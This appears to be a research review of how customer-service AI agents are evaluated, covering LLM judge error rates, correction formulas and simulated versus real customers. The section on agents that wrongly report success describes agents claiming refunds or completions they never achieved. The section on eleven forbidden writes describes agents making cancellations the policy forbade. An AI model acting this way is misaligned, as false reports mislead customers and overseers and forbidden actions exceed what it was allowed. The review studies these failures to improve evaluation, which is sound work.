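Reporting how often a judge passes failures and how often it rejects successes is more informative than reporting only its overall agreement with experts. Ma and colleagues compared several LLM judges of the assistant with the majority verdict of three experts, who passed 44 of 100 episodes. Claude 4.5 Sonnet agreed with the experts on 86 episodes and Qwen 3.5 on 87. But Sonnet passed 4% of the episodes the experts had failed and rejected 27% of those they had passed, while the figures for Qwen were 18% and 7%. The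 assistant's success rate would therefore be 34% by Sonnet's verdicts and 51% by Qwen's, compared with 44% by the experts'.

*Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) tested judges on 29 τ-bench retail episodes, all of which had failed. One judge flagged 21 of them and another flagged 25. A judge that flagged every episode would have scored 29, because the test included no successful episodes and so could not measure how often judges flag a success by mistake.

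When people and LLM judges give ratings instead of verdicts, researchers often use a rank correlation, usually Spearman's, to compare how the two rank the conversations. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical, even if the judge rates every conversation a full point too high. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) therefore follows its correlation test with kappa, and the standard to meet is the 0.80 kappa among its human raters.

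### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

If a tester knows how often a judge makes each kind of error, they can work back from the reported success rate to the true one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula that epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests:

true rate = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

Here p is the share of episodes the judge passes, q₁ is the share of true successes it passes, and q₀ is the share of true failures it rejects.

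If a judge passes 80% of episodes, accepts 95% of true successes and rejects 60% of true failures, the formula gives a true success rate of (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.55, or about 73%. In 100 episodes with 73 true successes, this judge would accept about 69 of the successes and wrongly pass about 11 of the 27 failures, which matches the 80% pass rate.

The same judge would overrate a weak agent and underrate a very good one. An agent that always failed would score 40%, and one that always succeeded would score 95%. The two errors cancel out at a true success rate of about 89%. The judge would also understate differences between agents, so a true gap of 10 points would appear as only 5.5.

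The correction is only as accurate as the judge's estimated error rates, which come from episodes that people have labeled. With 100 labeled successes and 100 labeled failures, the corrected 73% would have a 95% margin of error of roughly 8 percentage points, no matter how many more episodes the judge graded. Lee and colleagues recommend labeling a small pilot sample first, then labeling more successes or more failures, depending on which contributes more to the uncertainty.

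The correction is nearly useless for a poor judge, because it divides by q₁ + q₀ − 1, and dividing by a small number magnifies every sampling error. This denominator is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes successes and failures equally often. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends checking it before trusting any corrected score.

### A judge that passes nearly everything

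Im ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini as agents on 90 airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench, 24 times per task, for 2,160 episodes in total. GPT-4.1 mini also judged each episode twice. Im gave it the conversation, the tool calls and the simulated customer's instructions, but not the policy or the expected outcome.

The judge's two verdicts matched 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the outcome check on only 56.2% of the episodes. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the check had failed, and failed only 17 that the check had passed.

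By these counts, the judge passed about 96% of all episodes. It did hardly better than a judge that passed everything, which would have agreed with the check on 53.4% of episodes, and the kappa between the judge and the check is only about 0.07. The judge's consistency is also less impressive than it sounds, because two graders who each passed a random 96% of episodes would agree about 92% of the time.

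To find out which verdicts were right, Im and a colleague independently labeled 120 of the episodes. They saw the policy, the customer's instructions, the whole conversation and the writes, but not the automatic verdicts or expected outcomes. They judged whether the agent handled a legitimate request correctly or properly refused an illegitimate one (the task label), whether the situation at the end of the conversation complied with the policy (the policy label), and whether the agent made a write when one was needed and held back when it wasn't (the commitment label).

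The two annotators agreed on 84% of the task labels, 75% of the commitment labels and, in the second round, 74% of the policy labels. They settled their disagreements in a meeting. The table shows how often each evaluator agreed with the final labels, weighted to represent all 2,160 episodes. Im also tested a much stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, and a simple rule that checks only whether a write occurred when the task called for one.

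| Evaluator | Task | Policy | Commitment | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome check | 82% | 65% | 76% | 77% |
| Rule-based comparison | 77% | 60% | 71% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 58% | 67% | 58% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 62% | 67% | 60% | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74% | 60% | 67% | 69% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 58% | 46% | 56% | 65% |
| Calling every episode correct | 57% | 69% | 56% | – |

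The outcome check came closest to the annotators on the task label, but it still disagreed with them on 18% of the episodes, so it is also an imperfect reference. On the policy label, no evaluator did better than calling every episode compliant. This result is weak evidence about the evaluators, because agreement among the annotators on this label was low (kappa = 0.31).

Two of the judges agreed with the task labels 58% of the time but made opposite errors. According to Im's error rates, GPT-4.1 mini without the policy passed about 92% of the true failures. GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy passed none of them, but it failed about 74% of the true successes. GPT-4.1 mini's scores could not be usefully corrected, because the denominator in the correction formula would be about 0.04. An error of one point in its pass rate would then move the corrected score by more than 20 points.

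### Eleven forbidden writes

In 11 of the labeled episodes, the agent made a write it should not have made, as in the cancelled reservation. GPT-4.1 mini marked all 11 as passes. In the main experiment, it had received shortened versions of long conversations. Im repeated the test with the full text, and it still marked 10 as passes. Adding the policy did not help.

| Judge, with full conversations | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) |
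|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |

Im concludes that the policy made the strongest judge stricter but no better at telling which episodes should pass. Some of that strictness may be justified. The annotators judged compliance as of the end of the conversation and forgave missteps that the agent had corrected, but the policy also regulates procedure, such as when to ask for consent. Cao and colleagues found that procedural breaches are common in passing episodes. A judge that enforced every rule could therefore fail many of the 40 episodes for real breaches that the annotators did not count. Checking whether this happened would require reading the judge's explanations.

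Eleven cases is also a small sample. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 6 of them, which is consistent with a true pass rate from about 28% to 79%. All three judges were OpenAI models using the same basic prompt, so other models or instructions might do better.

The rule-based comparison, which does not use a language model, caught all 11 forbidden writes. This was guaranteed because the comparison flags every write that the task did not call for, and Im counted a write as forbidden only if the task did not call for one and the annotators rejected it. The comparison cannot tell a correct write from a wrong one, and it missed 29 of the 53 episodes in which the annotators rejected the agent's decision about a write. In most of those 29, the agent had made a write that the task called for, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

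The comparison also requires knowing whether each customer's request should lead to a write, and a live service lacks that information. Im suggests that companies specify this for each type of request, which would work for requests that the policy always allows or always forbids. But whether a cancellation is allowed depends on the ticket, the insurance and the time of booking, so the company would need a program that applies the policy to each case.

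### Agents that wrongly report success

The forbidden cancellation looked like a success because the customer got what they asked for. An agent can also claim a result it never achieved, such as a refund that isn't in the records. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) calls this a false success and looks for it in 9,876 τ²-bench episodes from eight recent models.

The outcome check had failed 1,730 of these episodes. A program searched their closing messages for claims of completion, such as "successfully", and for admissions of failure. It classified 616 episodes (36%) as false successes and 753 as honest failures. In the honest failures, the agent admitted that it could not help or handed the case over. The remaining messages were ambiguous. People checked 200 of the classifications and agreed with 91.5% of them.

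Five judges then graded about 95 false successes and 105 true ones. Advani measured them by AUROC, the probability that a judge finds a randomly chosen false success more suspect than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score, 0.64, when it could not see the agent's closing message. With the message it scored 0.58, and GPT-4o scored 0.49. Giving Sonnet the task's requirements did not help much, as it then scored 0.63. With about 200 episodes, each figure has a margin of roughly 0.08, so the differences between the judges are uncertain, but none of them was good at telling false successes from true ones.

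Advani attributes the poor results to the agents' confident language. Judges gave much higher success ratings to episodes whose closing messages claimed completion than to those whose messages admitted failure. They also detected failures far more easily when the agent admitted them than when it claimed success. The limit of 0.65 that Im cites for failed episodes in general therefore applies only to the failures that are hardest to spot.

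Some of the judges' apparent mistakes may also be errors in the labels. Advani treats the outcome check's verdict as the truth, but roughly half of the original airline tasks have known faults. When an agent does the right thing on a faulty task and truthfully reports that the job is done, it fails the check and the program classifies the episode as a false success. A judge that correctly passes the episode is then counted as wrong.

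As an alternative to an LLM judge, Advani trained a simple classifier to recognize the words that accompany false successes. It reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen, but only about 0.67 when trained on airline episodes and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. If each method flags 10% of episodes for human review, the classifier reportedly finds 72% of the false successes and the best judge 13%. This comparison favors the classifier, because the published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of its test episodes but nearly half of the judge's. Reviewing 10% of the judge's episodes could therefore find at most about a fifth of the false successes.

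False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. A judge that treats confident language as evidence of success will miss more of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's failures, so its error rate measured on one agent may not hold for another.

Correcting one agent's score with judge error rates measured on another can make a comparison worse than no correction at all. Suppose agent A truly succeeds in 70% of episodes and agent B in 65%. The judge accepts 95% of both agents' successes, but it rejects 60% of A's failures and only 30% of B's, because B sounds more confident. The judge then passes A 78.5% of the time and B 86.3%. If the tester corrects both scores with the error rates measured on A, A gets its true 70% but B gets 84%, so the worse agent's lead grows from about 8 points to 14.

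Fiedler found a real case of this with exam questions. When Mistral Large judged biology answers, the denominator in the correction formula was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Using the same error rates for both models can lead to high statistical confidence that the worse model is better. Fiedler therefore recommends labeling some answers from every model before deciding whether to use the same correction for all of them.

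### Complaints without a single right answer

Pass or fail verdicts work for a request that is either allowed or forbidden, such as a cancellation. But a hotel guest's complaint about a noisy room may have several acceptable responses, some better than others. Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) built 2,500 such cases for *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* from real complaints that customers posted to airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops and ride services. An LLM judge rates each conversation from 1 to 5 on how the agent treated the customer, how it went about resolving the complaint, and how appropriate the remedy was.

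Three annotators independently rated 200 conversations on the same scales. The cases have no working company records, so the annotators rated the conversations without reviewing record changes. The average correlation between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.77 to 0.83, so they ordered the conversations similarly. Ng and colleagues compared five judges with the annotators' combined ratings. Each cell below shows the rank correlation, then the average difference in points.

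| Rater | Treatment | Process | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.83 / 0.35 | 0.81 / 0.42 | 0.79 / 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 / 0.34 | 0.78 / 0.47 | 0.77 / 0.48 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.84 / 0.30 | 0.79 / 0.38 | 0.74 / 0.63 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 / 0.70 | 0.78 / 0.76 | 0.76 / 0.59 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.80 / 0.72 | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.74 / 0.55 |
| Annotators with each other | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

Some judges correlate more strongly with the human ratings than the annotators do with each other, but this does not show that they are better than a human rater. Ng and colleagues compared the judges with the combined ratings of three people, and each annotator with only one other person. Combined ratings are easier to match because individual quirks partly cancel out.

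The five judges have similar correlations but different average errors. On treatment, Llama 3.3 70B was off by an average of 0.70 points, more than twice GPT-4o mini's error. Llama and Qwen also generally gave higher scores. When GPT-4o mini was the service agent, its average score was 2.6 from the GPT-5 judge and 3.2 from Llama. A company that required an average of at least 3 before releasing an agent would reject it using the GPT-5 judge and accept it using Llama, even though both judges rank conversations much as people do.

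### Why reported agreement varies so much

Published agreement figures range from little better than chance to nearly perfect, even within one field. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies in which agreement between judges and experts ran from 66% to 96%. Such ranges partly reflect base rates, meaning the share of cases that humans passed. The Apple user judge agreed with humans 77% of the time, less than the 90% it would have scored by passing everything. Passing everything would have scored only 44% on the Apple assistant judge's task, far below that judge's 86%.

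The evidence given to the judge also matters, and the judges that came closest to people usually had some form of the correct answer. Apple's assistant judge had completion criteria and a list of record changes, and PayPal's judge had the expected final state. Advani's judges did poorly even with the task's requirements, but the failures in their test set were the most deceptive.

Human annotators and LLM judges may also have worked from different material. Ma and colleagues gave their annotators exactly what the judge had, so any disagreement came from reading the same evidence differently. Im's annotators had the policy, while the main judge did not. Giving the judge the policy raised its agreement on the task label by only 4 points, so the missing policy seems to explain little of its low agreement. Even when annotators and the judge share the same material, if it leaves out the company's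 records, both may believe in a refund that the agent never issued.

A judge's measured agreement with experts depends on how researchers combine the experts' verdicts. In one study in the healthcare review, a judge agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%. Agreement between two language models is even weaker evidence that a judge matches human judgment. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* uses kappa between pairs of judge models to test whether a grading rubric gives stable results. Kappa can show that stability, but two models can agree and both be wrong. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini would have agreed on most of the forbidden writes by passing them.

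A company that checks its own judge also has to choose which episodes people will read. If people read only the episodes the judge flagged, they will not find the failures it missed, which are nearly all of a lenient judge's errors. At the same pass rate, Im's first judge would have flagged about 44 of 1,000 live conversations, and all the failures it missed would have been among the other 956.

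## Simulated customers compared with real people

Even with perfect grading, a score is misleading if the simulated customer is easier or harder to serve than a real one. In 2026, two research teams measured this difference by having people replace the simulated customer in τ-bench. Each team kept the agent, the tasks and the outcome check the same, so any difference in the agent's success came from who played the customer or from chance.

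### Eighteen retail tasks

Before recruiting anyone, Seshadri and colleagues tested how an agent's score changed with the model that played the customer. The agent was always GPT-4o, and it attempted all 115 retail tasks three times with each customer model. It succeeded in 67.0% of episodes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of this 9-point range may be luck, since success rates with the same customer model had a standard deviation of up to 3.5 points across runs. But an agent could plausibly gain several points on a leaderboard just because its tester chose a different customer model.

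To choose tasks for the study with people, the team ran every retail task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. It then picked three tasks from each of the six success levels (0 to 5 successes). Each participant completed four of these 18 tasks in a chat window. The team had removed names and personality cues from the instructions, so participants didn't have to act sad or terse.

The agent succeeded in 45.2% of its episodes with US participants. With the simulated customer the figure was 50%, because of how the team had picked the tasks. The overall rates are therefore only about 5 points apart, but an overall rate can hide larger differences that cancel out. Calibration error measures these differences within groups of similarly difficult tasks:

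calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the agent's success rate with people on the tasks in group i, sᵢ is its rate with the simulated customer, and wᵢ is the group's share of the human episodes. The result for US participants was 15.1 percentage points. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on the three tasks it had never solved with the simulated customer, and 39.0% of the time on the three it had solved in 60% of simulated runs. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that testing with simulated customers underestimates agents on the hardest tasks and overestimates them on moderately difficult ones.

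### How much error a rerun would produce

Some of this error would appear even if people behaved exactly like the simulated customer. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task fails all five attempts about a third of the time, which puts the task in the 0% group. The agent will sometimes succeed on further attempts, so the success rate for the 0% group can only rise, and the rate for the 100% group can likewise only fall.

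To estimate the size of this effect, suppose the true success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. If the agent succeeded in c of the first five runs, its expected success rate in later runs is then (c + 1)/7.

| Success in the first five runs | Expected success in later runs | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14% | 14 |
| 20% | 29% | 9 |
| 40% | 43% | 3 |
| 60% | 57% | 3 |
| 80% | 71% | 9 |
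| 100% | 86% | 14 |

The average gap is 8.6 points, more than half of the 15.1 the team measured. This figure depends on the assumptions. With only three tasks in each group, chance differences between tasks don't average out, which raises it to about 11 points. But GPT-4o's results in the first τ-bench release suggest that it solved many tasks nearly always or nearly never. Assuming a spread of true success rates that matches those results lowers the 8.6 to about 7.

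The two largest gaps are harder to explain this way. In the 0% group, success with people was about twice the 14% expected from a rerun, and in the 60% group it fell by 21 points instead of the expected 3. Simulated customers probably do distort the scores, but by less than 15.1 suggests. The finding about moderately difficult tasks is also based on only three tasks.

Another five runs with the same simulated customer would have shown how much of the error is noise, but the paper's appendix doesn't include them. In the closest experiment, Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customer to be less polite and then regrouped the tasks. Eleven of the 18 tasks changed groups, which the researchers take as evidence that difficulty estimates are sensitive to the prompt. However, if success rates were evenly spread, about 11 tasks would change groups even with the same prompt.

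The same problem affects an experiment that gave the simulated customer a local first name and a home in Mumbai, Nairobi or Lagos. The calibration error fell by 7.9 points for Indian participants, rose by 8.6 for Kenyans and barely changed for Nigerians. These changes could be due to chance.

### Dialects and countries

Comparisons between groups of participants avoid the problem because they don't use the simulated success rates. In the US, the team recruited White participants who said they mostly spoke Standard American English and Black participants who said they mostly spoke African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The agent succeeded in 50.6% of episodes with the first group and 39.4% with the second. The difference was still statistically significant after the team accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty.

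The gap was widest among participants aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, although this group included only 22 AAVE speakers. With AAVE speakers, the agent more often chose the right action but got its details wrong, such as which item to exchange (39.0% of episodes, against 25.2%). The study can't show that wording caused these differences, because every AAVE speaker in it was Black and every speaker of Standard American English was White. Even so, a company testing with one standard simulated customer would miss them.

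Differences between countries were smaller. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the agent succeeded in 46.2% of episodes in India, 43.7% in Nigeria and 43.5% in Kenya. The rates for the two US groups of the same age were 49.2% and 41.0%, one above and one below all three. None of the country differences was statistically significant, but with about 40 participants per country, the study could easily have missed a difference of 10 percentage points.

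Human participants caused many of the failures in their episodes. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed episodes with people and 45 with the simulated customer. The customer alone was at fault in 62% of the episodes with people and 40% of the simulated ones, while the agent alone was at fault in 24% and 49%, respectively.

It is unclear how many of the participants' mistakes real customers would make. In one task, the participant has a card with $1,131 left and an order that costs more than $1,160. The participant must ask to split the payment, then to cancel the most expensive item, then to switch everything to cheaper versions, and finally to cancel the whole order. A participant who overlooks one of these steps can fail the task. Real customers also forget things and change their minds, but they aren't following written instructions that they could misread.

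### Four differences in behavior

Zhou and colleagues ran a larger comparison, with GPT-5.2 as the agent on all 165 original retail and airline tasks. Three US residents played the customer in each task, giving 495 conversations, and 31 language models played the same customers. The team kept a conversation only if an LLM judge found that the participant had played the role properly and answered the survey carefully. The human data therefore probably contain fewer careless mistakes than unfiltered conversations would.

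Simulated customers differ most visibly from real people in style. People often wrote in fragments, and 29% of their messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o used words such as "please" or "thanks" in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people.

Simulated customers also tend to give more information at once. When the agent asked one participant for a name and zip code, he typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o answered the same question in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. The participant took eight turns to return the air purifier, and GPT-4o took three.

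Some simulated customers expressed doubt more often than real people, and others less often. GPT-4o hedged in 14.6% of its messages, twice as often as people. In a luggage exchange, for example, it wrote that it might be "cursed with bad luck today". UserLM-8B, a model trained to imitate users, hedged in only 3% of its messages.

Finally, people are blunter than simulated customers when something goes wrong. In an airline task, the agent brought up the wrong reservation, and the participant repeated "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o, as the simulated customer, apologized, asked for help finding the right one, and told the agent to add three bags to the reservation the agent had found. Zhou and colleagues measured such reactions by searching all of a customer's messages for certain words, so their figures include changes of plan unrelated to the agent's mistakes.

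### A similarity score for simulated customers

The team combined these differences into an index from 0 to 100, which is the average of six scores. The first four each cover one kind of behavior and average the scores of the individual behaviors within it. A behavior's score is twice the smaller of the two rates, divided by their sum and multiplied by 100. For GPT-4o, politeness scores 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) × 100, or 48, and short messages score 7. The fifth score is 100 minus the calibration error in points. The sixth measures how closely the model's answers to a survey about the agent match the participants' answers.

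People scored 92.7 when the team compared groups of participants with one another. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. For example, GPT-4o mini scored 72.1, higher than Claude Opus 4 at 59.2.

The models look much better on calibration error alone. Two groups of participants differed by 8.1 points on average, so even a perfect simulated customer would have an error not far below that. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also had an error of 8.1, GPT-4o had 9.6 and GPT-5.1 had 17.2. Zhou and colleagues grouped the tasks by the agent's average success across all 31 models, which largely avoids the drift that five runs produce. GPT-4o's error here is lower than its 15.1 in the retail study, which fits the suspicion that noise inflated that figure, although the agents and tasks also differed.

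Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 60.3 on the overall index, so a model can write very differently from people and still predict the agent's success about as well as any other. Calibration error is the most relevant measure for a tester who only wants a realistic pass rate. The rest of the index matters more for questions such as how an agent handles short, incomplete messages.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of episodes with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that simulated customers, reaching 77.8% with one of them. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" and attribute it to simulated customers who volunteer information and rarely get annoyed. The 14-point gap is for the most favorable of 31 models, so a typical gap is smaller. The experiment did not test which behavior makes the tasks easier. If human participants caused as many failures here as in the retail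 study, their mistakes also explain part of the gap.

### When participants and the outcome check disagree

After each conversation, participants reported whether the agent had completed the task. They reported success in 70.6% of the episodes that failed the outcome check and 67% of those that passed. They rated the other 33% of passing episodes unsuccessful or only partly successful.

Participants could answer "No (policy issue)" when the agent correctly refused a request, and the check passed 81% of the episodes that got this answer. If the 33% includes these refusals, it overstates how often participants and the check disagreed.

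Faulty tasks explain another part of the disagreement, because Zhou and colleagues used the original expected outcomes, without later corrections. The Amazon audit's estimates of the highest achievable scores imply that about 24 tasks were unsolvable, which would account for 72 of the 495 episodes. Participants called about 127 episodes successful that had been scored as failures. Even if all 72 were among these, more than 40% of the 127 would need another explanation.

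Participants may have believed an agent that wrongly reported success. The interface showed them the tool calls, but checking these against the task takes effort. A participant may also have forgotten to make the second of two requests and left satisfied. The final records would then not match the expected outcome, even though the agent did everything it was asked. Experts would have to review the disputed episodes to find out how often each happened.

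Language models also answered the survey differently from participants. GPT-5.1 rated the agent much more human-like than participants did, by 1.11 points on a three-step scale, and gave higher ratings for willingness to use it again. It rated task completion slightly lower than participants did.

### Participants with borrowed goals

In both studies, researchers gave participants goals to pursue. Chen (2026) objects in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* that such participants can't show when real customers lose interest, because they never had to want anything. Chen instead used 2,790 conversations between an automated sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, of whom 793 eventually paid.

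At several points in a conversation, Chen had a language model read the exchange so far and write the customer's next message. Another model then rated the simulated message and the customer's real one from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). The simulated messages scored 0.09 points higher than the real ones for people who later bought, and 0.40 points higher for people who didn't. Among those who didn't buy, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with only 13.5% of the simulated ones.

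Chen then told the model that it could be bored, impatient or unresponsive. This cut the overall bias to about a fifth, but the difference between buyers and non-buyers hardly changed. Chen concludes that better prompts can't solve the problem.

That conclusion is too strong, because even a perfect simulator would show such a difference. It would see only the conversation, while a real customer's reply also reflects a private intention. Even if its mix of replies were exactly right, it would on average sound more interested than customers who later left and less interested than those who later paid. The prompted model's errors moved toward this pattern, so the prompt may have fixed most of what a prompt could fix.

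The original bias still matters for service tests because a model that rarely resists poorly simulates a customer who gives up on a refund after the third question. The effect may be smaller than in sales, though, because a customer with a faulty order has a reason to continue the conversation.

### Digital twins of forty shoppers

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, tried to imitate particular people instead of customers in general. Forty participants each did two tasks with Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, such as looking for a monitor for a home office or a jacket for a hike. They also described their income, personality, shopping habits and daily routines. The team gave each description to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which repeated that participant's tasks on the live website as a "digital twin".

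In aggregate, the twins sent about as many messages per session as people did (2.1 compared with 1.9) and largely matched their decisions on whether to buy. The match on buying is weak evidence of accuracy, though, because every participant chose a product. The twins did so in 76 of 80 sessions, and a program that always bought something would have matched people perfectly.

A twin picked the same product as its human in only 1.3% of cases, or 1 session in 80. It also clicked on more recommendations and asked more follow-up questions than the person did, and the similarity between their sequences of actions was only 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two strangers would rarely choose the same monitor from Amazon's catalog either, so the 1.3% doesn't prove that the personal descriptions were useless. Comparing each twin with other participants would have shown whether it resembled its own human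 more than a stranger.

The twins' written feedback was also more positive. They mostly praised how well Rufus organized information. Participants complained that they saw fewer options than in a normal search, and one was annoyed that Rufus had guessed the wrong gender. A company that relied only on the twins would have missed these complaints.

### Predicting a score or ranking agents

People talked with only one agent in each of the two τ-bench studies. The results therefore show how well simulated customers predict that agent's success, but not whether they identify the better of two agents. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent and found that the simulated customers ranked in much the same order for realism, but no participants talked with that agent.

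The best evidence on rankings comes from outside customer service. In *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), 107 people held 909 conversations with nine assistants that tutored them in math or helped them write a document. The participants rated each assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the users in new conversations with the same assistants, and a language model rated those conversations.

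The researchers averaged the ratings for each assistant at each difficulty level, or for each type of document, and compared the human and simulated rankings. With a basic prompt, the rank correlation was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for writing. It rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when GPT-4o also received a profile of the user, with traits such as message length, feedback style and, for writing, what they want in the document. Some of the remaining error comes from the rating model, because its correlations with people's ratings were only 0.83 and 0.89 when it graded their original conversations.

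The profiles came from the same conversations that the simulation was supposed to reproduce. A company with old chat logs could build similar profiles, but they would describe past customers, and the correlation might be lower for new ones. Dou and colleagues also found that when two people each discussed the same topic with the same assistant, they gave different ratings 78.5% of the time, and 41.9% of pairs differed by more than one point.

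A simulated user can help rank systems even when it doesn't write like a person. *AutoSim* (2026) tests simulated users of a conversational search engine. Their messages averaged 37.5 words, compared with 12.8 for real users, but a language model's relevance judgments still ranked the search systems much as official human assessments did. Realism still helped, because retraining the simulated user to write more like people removed a bias in the evaluation that prompting had left in place.

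*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) proposes that simulated users used to compare agents should respond to good and bad work as real users do, and apply the same standards to every agent. A simulated customer that thanks every agent equally warmly would fail this requirement. For customer service tests, Zhou and colleagues suggest a compromise in which developers compare many agents using simulated customers, have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and report whether the ranking holds.

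### Making simulated customers more human

The simplest remedy is to tell the model how people behave. Zhou and colleagues prompted GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt, push back and show frustration. They tried this prompt on 50 tasks.

| Measure | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
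| Messages with doubt | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages with dashes | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Messages with emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Calibration error, in points | – | 18 | 29 |
| Similarity index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The model became less polite and held back more information, but it expressed too much doubt and showed even less emotion. The agent's success with the simulated customer also became a worse predictor of its success with people. The test used one prompt and one model, so another prompt might work better. But an instruction can change behaviors it wasn't meant to affect, and a developer would notice only by comparing the result with human conversations.

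A model trained on human conversations can simulate customers without a written description of human behavior. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that assistants appear considerably weaker when they talk with models trained on real users' messages. It takes this as a sign that polite simulated users had hidden the assistants' weaknesses.

Zhou and colleagues tested four specialized models and reached a different conclusion. The agent succeeded less often with all four than with people, but the models' similarity scores were also low, from 46.9 to 67.2, and UserLM-8B sometimes forgot its role and introduced itself as a customer service agent. Zhou and colleagues think the models were too weak to follow complicated customer instructions. A simulated customer's mistakes also lower the agent's score, so a lower score alone doesn't show that the simulation is realistic.

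A controlled experiment shows that human data can improve a simulated user when the underlying model stays the same. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) built two simulated users from one 14-billion-parameter model. They prompted one to play a user and trained the other on users' messages from a large collection of real chats. They then trained a small assistant with each simulator, and 283 people compared the results. Participants preferred the assistant trained with the prompted simulator over the untrained assistant 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the other simulator over the untrained one 58% of the time.

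On a separate automatic benchmark, personality descriptions improved the prompted version's results but did not close the gap. Human data helped most with open-ended work such as creative writing. Suh and colleagues found no significant difference in math and coding, where there is usually a correct answer, and service tasks with one expected outcome may be closer to math in this respect. The study measured how useful simulated users are for training assistants, not how accurately they test them.

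The newest trained models are competitive with much larger ones. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports that its 9-billion-parameter simulated user scored 65.7 on an index of similarity to human conversations, compared with 64.9 for Claude Opus 5 and 64.1 for GPT-5.5. A small model is cheaper to run thousands of times, but its lead in realism here is slight. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compares 24 simulated users on coding and writing tasks and finds that combining two with different habits comes closer to the variety of real users than either one alone. A customer service test could similarly divide its episodes among several customer models.

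A simulated customer's realism score also depends on how developers measure realism. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) describes a simulated customer for service calls that was rewarded during training for scoring well on a set of grading criteria. An LLM judge later evaluated it on some of the same criteria. People mostly agreed with the judge in spot checks, but a model will naturally do well on criteria it was trained to meet. *Back in Style* (2026), a pilot study with five customer service agents, defines each customer by numerical rates of stylistic features, so an ordinary program can check whether the model kept to them and no judge is needed.

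The closest match to real service customers so far comes from the telecom company Orange. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026) trained small models on about 88,000 technical support chats between human employees and customers who had real problems rather than role-played ones. Sixteen Orange employees then compared pairs of conversations without knowing which were real. On a chess-style rating of realism, real conversations scored 1111 and those from the best trained model, which had only half a billion parameters, scored 1103. GPT-4o mini, given only a prompt, scored 845.

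A program trained to tell the two kinds of conversation apart was still right 97.7% of the time, so the trained model's conversations differ from real ones in ways that people barely notice. The trained model played both the customer and the employee in these conversations. Veyret and colleagues did not test it with a service agent that uses tools, so it is unknown whether an agent would succeed as often with this simulated customer as with real ones.

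## Satisfaction, task success and the choice between agents

Developers often use simulated customers to decide whether to replace an agent with a new version. Both versions talk with the same customers, an LLM judge scores the conversations, and the developer releases the version with the higher average score. Intercom's *Announcing Evals and Releases* describes a commercial tool for this kind of testing, in which a simulated conversation fails if it misses any criterion. A program checks some criteria, and an LLM judge assesses the rest.

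This procedure assumes that the better version scores higher and that a high score means the agent did the task. Bodhwani and colleagues at Amazon tested both assumptions in GAUGE. Their judges ranked agents well unless the agents were closely matched, but conversations that people found satisfying failed as often as the rest.

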